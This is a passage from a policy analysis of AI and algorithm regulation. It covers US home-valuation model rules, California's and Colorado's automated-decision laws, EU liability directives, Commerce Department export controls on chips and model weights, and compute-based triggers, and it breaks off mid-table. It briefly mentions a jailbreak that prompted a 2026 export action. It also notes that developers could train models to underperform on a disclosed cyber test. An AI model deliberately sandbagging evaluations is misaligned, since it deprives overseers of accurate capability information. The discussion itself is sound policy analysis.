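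A rule that lasts only five years can still be useful if it does enough good in that time. The radios NHTSA proposed to require might have prevented many crashes even if a better design had later replaced them, although carmakers would have had to support both designs as long as the older cars were on the road. Nobody can say how much good the delay from the export limits did, because the government never found out what the buyers would have done with the computers.

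## Which AI-specific rules were adopted, and how did they change on the way?

Nearly all the rules described so far failed, so they can't show on their own what makes a rule fail. If rules that lasted had definitions just as broad, or cost firms just as much, then neither breadth nor cost explains much. The closest comparison with the SEC's analytics proposal is a federal rule on home-valuation software, which six agencies proposed in June 2023, a month before the SEC voted.

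### A rule that Congress ordered

Automated valuation models estimate a house's price from recent sales and facts about the property. Mortgage lenders use them to check that a house is worth enough to secure a loan. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to set quality standards for these models. The agencies published the final rule, *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), in the Federal Register in August 2024. The CFPB's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Help Ensure Credibility and Integrity* describes it as "substantially similar" to the proposal.

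The rule is technology-specific because its duties apply when a lender uses a computer model, but not when it relies on a human appraiser's own judgment. Congress also limited the rule by use, to models that mortgage lenders and firms that turn mortgages into securities use to value a person's main home. It doesn't cover a website that estimates house prices for the public. Among the models it covers, the rule treats a neural network the same as a simple formula based on floor area.

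A lender must have policies and controls designed to ensure high confidence in automated valuation estimates, protect against manipulated data, avoid conflicts of interest and require random testing. The National Association of Realtors' *Final Rule on Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* notes that these four requirements come from the statute and that the agencies added a fifth on fair housing. The requirements set no sample size or accuracy score. Some commenters wanted more detailed standards, while others wanted to keep the freedom to design their own checks. Some thought the fair housing requirement was unnecessary because discrimination in lending was already illegal. The agencies kept the flexibility and the fair housing requirement.

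The rule took effect on 1 October 2025, the date given in the FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). Because lenders comply mainly by keeping internal policies, outsiders can't easily tell whether valuations have become more accurate or fairer. President Trump's April 2025 order on disparate impact has probably weakened the fair housing part, as it did the civil rights rule for hospitals.

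The valuation rule and the SEC's proposal both relied on Dodd-Frank, and both called for firms to look for conflicts of interest in their models. But Congress had ordered the six agencies to act, while it had only allowed the SEC to do so. The valuation rule also covered one task, while the SEC's proposal covered almost anything a broker or adviser might compute for an investor. Because they differed in both ways, we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered more. Even with that order, the agencies took 13 years to propose a rule.

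### California's definition, draft by draft

California is a better test of breadth because its privacy regulator had a mandate from voters and started with a very broad definition. Proposition 24, which voters approved in 2020, created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) and required it to write rules letting people opt out of businesses' "automated decisionmaking technology" and get information about how it works.

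The CPPA's first attempt, *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023), covered any software or process that used personal information and computation even to "facilitate" a human decision. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft California AI Regulations Become One Step Closer to Reality* (2023) noted that the draft could cover Microsoft Excel and that board members disagreed about whether it covered all software.

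The table shows how the definition changed by applying the main test in each version to a landlord who gets a computer-generated score for each applicant. It leaves out a clause on profiling.

| Version | What the technology has to do | She glances at the score | She relies mainly on the score | Software rejects applicants by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Make or execute a decision, or "facilitate" a human one | Covered | Covered | Covered |
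| March and November 2024 | Execute a decision, replace a human one or "substantially facilitate" it | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| May 2025, adopted that July | Replace or "substantially replace" a human decision | Not covered | Covered only if she doesn't really review it | Covered |

In the 2024 versions, a tool "substantially facilitated" a decision if its output was a "key factor" in it. The final version doesn't cover a tool if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. As written, the rules therefore still cover a landlord who approves whatever the software recommends.

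None of these changes excluded simple technology. The CPPA's *Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024) exempted calculators and spreadsheets, but not a spreadsheet whose formulas decide which employees to dismiss. The agency later deleted that example, but according to the National Law Review, a spreadsheet still counts if it replaces a human decision. The agency also deleted its definition of artificial intelligence because the rules no longer used the term. The SEC's critics had complained about spreadsheets too, and California addressed the same complaint by basing coverage on how much the decision depends on the tool. An adviser who uses a spreadsheet to inform her own judgment is therefore not covered, and firms have no incentive to switch to older software.

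### What else California cut

The agency also shortened the list of "significant decisions" to which the rules apply. It kept lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare but removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods such as groceries. It dropped the duties specific to training generative models and those for businesses that profile people for behavioural advertising, which targets them according to their past activity. It narrowed the duties on tracking people in public so that they cover only places such as clinics, shelters and places of worship.

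A covered business still has to tell people before it uses the technology on them, explain afterwards how it reached a decision, and usually offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. It also has to assess the risks to their privacy.

The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* estimates the ten-year cost of the whole package at $4.835 billion, down from $9.725 billion. Most of the remaining cost is for cybersecurity audits, which have nothing to do with automated decisions. The automated-decision rules account for only $448 million. Part of the drop in the audit estimate came from correcting an assumption that the agency thought had been wrong from the start.

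LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules* reports that first-year costs fell from $834 million to $143 million. Those figures apparently cover only the automated-decision rules, since CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, cites an official first-year cost of $3.5 billion for the original package. The agency also expected that 90% of the businesses first covered would no longer be, leaving 5,233. The average cost per business therefore rises from about $16,000 to about $27,000. The remaining firms may be heavier users, so this doesn't prove that the duties grew, but the saving seems to have come more from exempting firms than from reducing what each one must do. The agency based the 90% on its own "knowledge and expertise", so the real number of covered firms could be quite different.

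### Who persuaded the agency?

Most of the submissions on the agency's November 2024 proposal supported the broader draft, which was not adopted. The agency received 630 submissions, with 1,664 pages of written comments. According to the transcript in the CPPA's *California Privacy Protection Agency Board Public Meeting* (2025), about 430 were part of a letter-writing campaign that supported the draft. Roughly 165 came from industry groups and similar organisations, and 13 from civil society groups.

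The industry comments had more effect, which fits Yackee and Yackee's findings on federal rules. ICLE objected that basic spreadsheet analysis could meet the definition, that small firms would face heavy costs, and that broad rules could "quickly prove obsolete". It wanted the agency to focus on consequential decisions, and the final version largely does.

Another argument, made in one comment in the CPPA file, was that the agency had no legal authority to regulate a program that only carries out a decision already made. The comment gave the example of a law firm that decides to pay a bonus to everyone who works more than a set number of hours, then uses a program to find those people. The agency did delete the word "execute", but said it did so because the word duplicated "replace".

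The strongest pressure came from people inside the agency or with power over it. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member, thought the draft went beyond the statute and burdened businesses too much, according to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. He had sponsored Proposition 24, so his objection is hard to dismiss as hostility to privacy law. Governor Gavin Newsom then wrote to the board urging it to scale back the rules, and KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* describes his letter as unusual. Two leaders who were seen as favouring consumers, according to LAist, had also left the agency.

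Board members disagreed about how much to fear a lawsuit. IAPP's *CPPA trims requirements from proposed ADMT rules* reports that Jennifer Urban, who chaired the board, thought the discussion itself was "inviting litigation". The agency also had to finish the rules by November 2025, a year after formally proposing them, and any substantive change meant another round of comments. This gave California's board a strong reason to agree on a text, whereas the SEC could leave its proposal pending.

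Seventy commenters submitted 575 pages on the revised draft, according to the National Law Review's *California Privacy Regulator Moves to Finalize Long-Awaited CCPA Regulations*. Some still called the definitions too broad, but the CPPA disagreed in its *FSOR Appendix B*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) still thought the costs outweighed the benefits. The agency made no more substantive changes. Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules* (2025) reports that the agency's board adopted the rules unanimously on 24 July 2025 and that both sides complained. The state gave final approval in September, and Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* notes that the package took effect on 1 January 2026, with some duties phased in later. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated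 decisions.

### What California's critics think it lost

*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) argues that the human-involvement test rests on a mistaken view of how people use these tools. People tend to trust a computer's answer too much, and an employer may give them little time to question it. A landlord who reads every file but nearly always follows the score can still pass on the score's mistakes. The center, a privacy research group, wanted the rules to cover tools that "assist or replace" human decisions, which would have restored most of the 2023 draft's breadth.

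EPIC's better argument is that the rule is hard to enforce. Each business decides for itself whether its staff are involved enough, and a business that wrongly exempts itself never sends people the notice that might prompt a complaint. EPIC says this has already happened in New York City, where a law on hiring software covers tools that "substantially assist" an employer's decision. Officials there struggle to identify employers who should be complying but aren't. California also dropped a plan to make businesses submit shortened risk assessments every year. Businesses now send mainly counts and a certification under penalty of perjury, although the agency can demand a full report.

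Removing the words "access to" from the definition of a significant decision created another gap. According to EPIC, the rules don't apply when a business uses an algorithm to set rents or healthcare prices that many people can't afford, because the business hasn't formally denied anyone housing or healthcare.

These losses are serious, but the rules still have value. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* warns about a person "signing off on hundreds of automated decisions a day", but says Californians will still have more protection than people in most states. The agency has also said it may revisit both definitions.

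### Colorado's law, replaced before it began

Colorado's legislature passed its AI Act in 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it that May. The Act required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and to manage and document the risks. Lawmakers spent the next two years trying to revise it.

Colorado first postponed the start of its AI Act from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The AI company xAI challenged the Act in federal court, and the state attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer. The court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Governor Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, so the original Act never took effect.

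Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, attributes criticism of Colorado's 2024 AI law to its broad scope, its burden on businesses and uncertainty about how to comply. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) gives more weight to events outside Colorado, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay parts of its own AI Act. Concern about overregulation led Colorado to set up a bipartisan committee, whose recommendations became the new law. A change in party control can't explain the reversal, because Democrats held the governorship and both chambers throughout. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports broad support from both parties.

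When Colorado replaced its AI Act, it changed the duties imposed more than the systems covered. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the old law's focus on "high-risk" AI with the new one's focus on technology used for "consequential decisions", but the old Act's high-risk systems were already those that shaped such decisions, for example on hiring or lending. DLA Piper also notes that the new law has no affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The remaining provisions mostly concern notice, documentation and consumers' rights, and apply when a tool "materially influences" a decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

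Those words would probably cover the landlord who relies mainly on a score but makes the final choice herself. California's rules may not cover her. Colorado therefore ended up with a wider trigger than California, but with no general duty to prevent discrimination. Ordinary civil rights law still forbids discrimination.

### Two European directives from the same day

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a technology-specific AI Liability Directive and a technology-neutral revision of the Product Liability Directive. Both dealt with who pays when software causes harm, but only the revised Product Liability Directive passed.

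Since 1985 EU law has made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if nobody was careless, but it was unclear whether software alone counted as a product. The revised directive, adopted in October 2024, counts software as a product unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside a business. If a defective app tells a diabetic to take a dangerous dose of insulin, the manufacturer can be liable whether the app uses a neural network or a formula written by a programmer. When a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the victim shows that this is likely. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

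The AI Liability Directive would have helped people whose claims depend on proving fault under national law. Suppose a recruiter's AI system rejects a woman because of her sex. She might be able to prove that the recruiter broke a legal duty meant to prevent this, but not how the breach affected the system's output. Under certain conditions, the directive would have let the court presume that link. The court could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system.

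In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among lawmakers. Industry groups had argued that another law was unnecessary after the AI Act and the new product rules. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected that withdrawing it would leave legal uncertainty and favour large companies. Consumer groups also wanted to keep it. The Commission put other stalled proposals on the same list, including a privacy regulation from 2017, so the list was partly a way to clear out old proposals, like the SEC's.

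The product directive passed even though it imposes stricter liability than the AI directive would have. Manufacturers can be liable under it even if they weren't careless, whereas the AI directive would have kept fault as the basis of a claim and mainly changed how people proved it. Neutrality may have helped the product directive because lawmakers could extend a principle they had accepted for decades and didn't have to agree on special treatment for AI. Once they had passed it, the AI directive seemed less necessary.

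The product directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so a rejected job applicant cannot use it to claim compensation for either.

### What the survivors have in common

| Measure | Legislature's role | Trigger | Duties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home valuation rule | Ordered it | Narrow | Flexible | In effect October 2025 |
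| California's rules | Voters ordered it | Broad, then narrow | Substantial for those covered | Adopted July 2025 |
| Product Liability Directive | Passed it | Nearly all products | Liability without fault | Adopted October 2024 |
| AI Liability Directive | Never passed it | AI that causes damage | Easier proof of fault | Withdrawn 2025 |
| Colorado's 2024 Act | Passed it | High-risk AI | Substantial | Replaced before it took effect |
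| SEC analytics proposal | Gave a general power | Very broad | Substantial | Withdrawn 2025 |
| CFTC's Reg AT, 2016 version | Gave a general power | About 120 large traders | Substantial | Withdrawn 2020 |

The clearest difference between the two surviving agency rules and the SEC's and CFTC's is that lawmakers or voters specifically ordered the surviving ones. An agency with only a general power can abandon a proposal without having to replace it. California's board couldn't drop the subject without ignoring the law that created the board, so opponents had to argue about what the rules would contain. The order also gave opponents a standard to hold the agency to, and the final rules are closer to that standard than the first draft was. But a legislature can change its mind, as Colorado's did, which matters for states such as California and New York that have written frontier AI laws directly.

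A narrow trigger seems to help a technology-specific rule but doesn't guarantee success. The CFTC cut its list of covered traders by more than two-thirds, and its rule still failed. A neutral law can succeed with an extremely broad trigger, as the Product Liability Directive did. Colorado's lawmakers kept much of their trigger and mainly cut duties, while California mainly cut the number of businesses covered. Both approaches produced a law that could pass, so there is no reason to think breadth is always the main problem.

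Lucky timing also helped. The six agencies published the home valuation rule three months before the 2024 election. If they had finished in February 2025, new leadership might well have delayed or rewritten it, although Congress's order would have remained. In California, the same party held the governorship throughout, but the governor still opposed the draft.

Seven cases are too few to measure any of these effects, and adoption is a low standard of success. The duties in California's rules on automated decisions haven't started. Colorado's new law isn't due to take effect until 1 January 2027, and Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* says the attorney general must write rules on its disclosures by then. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

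## What became of the US Commerce Department's rules on frontier AI?

The US Commerce Department tried to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and the chips needed to build them. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed a reporting requirement for developers in September 2024 and adopted a much bigger rule on chips and models in January 2025. BIS never finished the reporting rule or enforced the one on chips and models. In June 2026 the government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI anyway, without a published rule on when it would do so.

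### A report every quarter

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report to the government. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with a one-off mandatory survey in January 2024, then proposed a permanent reporting requirement in the Federal Register (2024). BIS based its authority on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence.

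BIS argued that makers of aircraft, missiles and satellites already used AI and would need the best models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore had to know who could supply such models, how reliable they were and how well their developers protected them from hackers. The government also had to prepare for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons, BIS argued. The Act easily covers the questions about supply. It less obviously supports a permanent duty to report safety tests, because it is a law about industrial capacity, though its wording on information is broad.

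A company would have had to notify BIS if it trained any AI model with more than 10^26 computational operations, acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations a second and a network faster than 300 gigabits a second, or planned to do either within six months. (At that theoretical speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.) The proposal used a statutory definition of AI that covers almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations, but the broad definition did no harm because the computing thresholds excluded nearly everyone.

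Notices were due in January, April, July and October. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. The questions had to cover:

- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from intruders
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour, and how the company guarded them
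- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave or show dangerous abilities, and what the company had done about them
- anything else about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

A company would have had to confirm each quarter, for seven quarters after its last reportable activity, that it had nothing new to report. The proposal would not have required anyone to run a test, meet a safety standard or get permission to release a model.

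BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering its questions would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. By comparison, the SEC's figures for its analytics proposal work out to about half a million hours a year just for finding and fixing conflicts of interest. BIS's estimate may have been low, since the agency reserved the right to ask about other subjects, but companies that spend billions of dollars on computing could have handled several times as many hours.

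The 30-day comment period ended on 11 October 2024. BIS particularly wanted advice on how often companies should report, how it should store their sensitive answers and whether the thresholds were right. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and BIS does not appear to have adopted the proposal or formally withdrawn it.

Few technology-specific rules are much narrower or cheaper to comply with than this one, so breadth and compliance burden are poor explanations for its failure. It was also too new to be out of date. The simplest explanation is that BIS was carrying out one president's order and the next president cancelled it. The Defense Production Act would still have allowed the reports, but Congress hadn't required them, unlike the standards for home-valuation software.

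### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. The United States already required licences to send advanced chips to China and some other countries. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that the new rule extended the requirement worldwide.

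The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks. Buyers in 18 close US allies, such as Britain and Japan, faced few limits. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out. Most countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, fell in between and faced limits on how much computing power they could import. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes how buyers could still get large clusters of chips if they accepted security and safety conditions.

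The rule also contained the first US export control on model weights. Someone who obtains a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, so controlling chips achieves less if the weights can leave the country freely. BIS again set the threshold at 10^26 training operations. A company needed a licence to send the weights of a model above that threshold anywhere in the world, and BIS would start from a presumption of refusal, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) adds that the control covered some weights produced abroad. BIS also warned American cloud companies to be careful when a foreign firm's US subsidiary trained a model on their machines and wanted to take the weights away.

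The control applied only to "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. A developer therefore needed a licence to send its weights to a data centre in Brazil, but could publish them without one, making them available to anyone, including the Chinese military. Although this looks perverse as security policy, it follows from export law, which generally does not restrict published information. A ban on publication would also have faced serious free speech objections.

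Nvidia, which designs most of the chips the rule covered, opposed it when BIS announced it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Foreign governments protested too. The Trump administration later adopted their complaint, saying that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Both objections were about the rule's breadth. It covered buyers in nearly every country, although the main worry was China. This was different from the breadth that troubled the SEC, because BIS had defined the chips precisely, by their performance.

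On 13 May 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Companies would have had to comply with most of it two days later.

### Why the comments explain little

The department abandoned the Diffusion Rule before the comment period was due to end on 15 May 2025. The objections that mattered had reached the department through lobbying, the press and foreign governments.

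The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from notice and comment, and BIS issued the Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule. Readers of the SEC and CFTC proposals can compare commenters' objections with the changes each agency made. Comments on an export rule, however, may concern decisions the department has already made, and the file doesn't include private objections from foreign governments. The Act also exempts export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review, which makes them harder to challenge in court.

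### Eighteen months without enforcement

The rule remained in the official regulations after Kessler's instruction, which neither withdrew nor rescinded it. BIS promised to rescind the rule formally and publish a replacement, and the government renamed the rule's entry in its regulatory agenda "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" (Federal Register, 2025). In the meantime, BIS issued guidance, including a warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls.

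Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed several possible replacements, from a stricter worldwide system without tiers to narrow controls on places where smugglers operate. The department sent a draft to the White House for review but withdrew it in March 2026.

Telling staff not to enforce a rule is quick, but it leaves companies unsure what the law is. The Diffusion Rule had restated some older requirements alongside new ones, and exporters could not tell whether the older ones still applied. One of these, from 2023, covered foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other embargoed countries. BIS did not confirm that it remained in force until 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). For a year, a company selling chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary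 in Malaysia could not be certain that it needed a licence, even though the government still wanted to control such sales.

### The November 2026 rule

Critics and supporters of the Diffusion Rule could both see a gap in the older chip controls. The controls applied when somebody shipped a chip, but a company can rent computing power over the internet without receiving any hardware. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power this way was not subject to export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore use chips it could not lawfully buy by renting access to them in a foreign data centre. The government had met a similar problem in the 1990s, when buyers linked small computers to get around export limits on large ones.

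BIS closed much of the gap with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it was published. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) makes the new duty depend on the technology, the amount of it and who uses it. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a firm that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

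Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022. An operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among linked data centres. The duty also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks because it saw no comparable danger in them.

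The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks diversion is most likely. American companies that file reports are exempt. This is close to one of the options Jenner & Block had listed. It is much narrower than worldwide licensing, and it drops the country ranking that had offended allies.

Data centres and exporters now have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. Exporters had to identify military buyers in the 1990s, and that experience gives little reason to expect the new checks to work well. But a limit based only on computing speed would cover every large cloud customer in the world, including the many that do not concern US officials.

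The November rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, which BIS notes it "never enforced". Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the classification for model weights (4E091). It keeps the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and an exception for chip manufacturing. BIS's summary of the rule announces no new control on weights. The United States therefore has detailed published limits on the chips that can train a frontier model, but its only specific control on exporting the finished model, which no company ever had to comply with, is gone.

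The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

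### "Super intelligence"

The department used to write "artificial intelligence", but in the November rule and its announcement it wrote "super intelligence" or "SI". It was following an executive order of 29 September 2026 that tells agencies to use the new term in official documents. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that is far more capable than people, so a reader might think the rule applies only to machines of that kind.

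The order's term "super intelligence" has no statutory definition of its own. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, another Wiley alert, explains that the order uses the existing definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. BIS used the same definition in its 2024 reporting proposal. The definition is broad enough to include a program that suggests films.

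*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition, which made it due on 28 November. Only Congress could put a definition into statute. The change of name does not affect the chip controls, because they depend on a chip's classification and the amount of computing power. It could matter if a future rule used the word to decide who was covered, and Wiley warns that federal terms may come to differ from those in state laws and industry standards.

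### Acting without a specific rule

In 2026 the government began to intervene in the release of models. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which national security agencies would build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. As Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, developers could then ask whether an unreleased model qualified for government review. The government would get access to qualifying models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to the legal publication Lawfare, and the White House cancelled the signing of that draft after technology leaders objected. One fear was that a voluntary review could become a licensing system.

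The order included an explicit statement that it created no mandatory licensing system. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that the order cited no statute that would allow such a system, and argues that courts would quickly block one without support from Congress.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers against the AI company Anthropic, which had launched its Claude Fable 5 model three days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes the action as a ban on foreigners using the model. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models and restored them on 1 July. The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says the company and the government disagreed about how serious it was. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports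 that the warning about the jailbreak apparently came from Amazon, and criticises the decision for not being based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

The action is also hard to reconcile with the department's past advice. BIS had long held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server without downloading it does not receive an export, and most people use chatbots this way. The department may have had a good legal answer, but the ban lasted less than three weeks, which left little time to test it in court.

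OpenAI followed on 26 June, when it confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations that the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company did this under pressure from the administration and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI had welcomed the June order only weeks earlier.

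The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and a Lawfare analysis in October also described the result as de facto licensing. That description seems fair, because a developer that has watched the government force a competitor's product off the market will think carefully before declining a request for early access, regardless of the order's terms on licences.

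### Discretion or a published threshold?

| Measure | What brings a company or model under it | Can a company tell in advance? | Public comment | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting proposal, 2024 | Training above 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster | Yes | Before adoption | Never adopted |
| Control on weights, January 2025 | Private weights of models above 10^26 operations | Yes | After adoption | Never enforced, now removed |
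| Export action, June 2026 | A decision about particular models | No | None | Models restored 1 July |
| Voluntary framework, 2026 | Classified test of cyber abilities | Only by asking | None | Reportedly final, unpublished |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Advanced chips above a set amount, used for certain foreign customers | Mostly | After it took effect | In force |

Developers can plan around a published threshold because they know, before a training run starts, roughly how much computing it will use. They could have prepared for the 2024 reports months ahead. Anthropic, by contrast, learned of the objection to Fable 5 after customers had begun to use it. The classified test is only somewhat better, because a developer can ask about a model before releasing it but can't work out the answer for itself. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong,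 points out that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so the people building a model may not be allowed to know what would bring it under review.

The best argument for discretion is that some dangers appear only after release. A new jailbreak doesn't depend on how many operations went into training, so no training threshold would have caught it. The department also acted within days, whereas BIS took almost eleven months to turn Biden's order into a proposal, which it didn't finish. But speed doesn't require secrecy or improvisation. BIS sent out its mandatory survey within three months of the same order. And when the government orders a recall of a defective car, it also responds to a particular product after sale, but under a statute that defines a defect and gives the manufacturer a chance to dispute the finding.

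Keeping parts of the cyber test secret is also reasonable, because a full list of the tasks would show attackers what to try and let developers train a model to do badly on them. These risks do not justify hiding how long a review takes, who makes the decision or how a company can contest it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that a trigger, whether published or classified, should only decide which models get a closer look, and that officials should be able to update it.

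The lack of a written rule makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Nvidia and foreign governments could criticize the Diffusion Rule because they could read it. A developer that has "volunteered" for review has no order to appeal, and outsiders can't compare how the government treated two companies. Transformer raises the possibility that the action against Anthropic had less to do with safety than with the administration's dislike of the company. That may be wrong, but a published standard would have made it much easier to check.

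Informal pressure also works only on companies that need the government's goodwill. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, and quotes a lobbyist who says the framework was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. A formal licence requirement would have much the same weakness, since the United States can't recall weights that a Chinese company has already published.

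Another Lawfare article cites the success of these Chinese models to argue that chip controls are a bad example for controls on models. It says Chinese developers narrowed the gap during three years of tightening restrictions, and that their open models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61% of usage among the top models. This evidence is weaker than it looks because OpenRouter users can easily switch to whatever is cheapest, so traffic there reflects price as much as ability. Chinese developers might also have caught up faster with unlimited chips. Even so, the article gives reason to doubt that denying access abroad will preserve an American lead for long.

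The abandoned reporting rule would have helped in June 2026. If Fable 5 took more than 10^26 operations to train, which seems likely, Anthropic would have had to tell BIS about the training run beforehand and then answer questions about its red-team results. Officials would have known that the model was coming and could have raised their concerns about its safeguards before the release. The rule would not have let the department stop the release, though, and it might not have revealed this jailbreak.

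## How should a rule for frontier AI define what it covers?

A legislature might want the developers of the most capable AI models to test them for dangerous abilities, report the results and guard the models against theft. Most AI systems don't need these requirements, so the law has to specify the few models it covers. It could select them by how much computation was used to train them, by what they can do in tests, or by the size of their developer. Alternatively, the legislature could pass a law that doesn't mention AI and makes whoever causes a disaster legally responsible for it.

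| Trigger | Example | What it tends to miss | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act | Small models with dangerous abilities | Train to just below the line |
| Measured capability | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Abilities nobody has tested for | Avoid testing |
| Developer's size or spending | Carnegie proposal of 2025 | Dangerous models from small firms | Divide the spending among companies |
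| Conduct or harm | Negligence law | Everything before the harm | Have too little money to pay |

### The compute arithmetic

A developer can estimate training compute with simple arithmetic. A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores what it learns in numbers called parameters. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust the parameter. Training therefore takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations.

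Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 20 trillion tokens of text (2 × 10^13) therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Training a model a tenth of the size on the same text takes 1.2 × 10^25.

| Measure | Threshold | Model at 1.2 × 10^26 | Model at 1.2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
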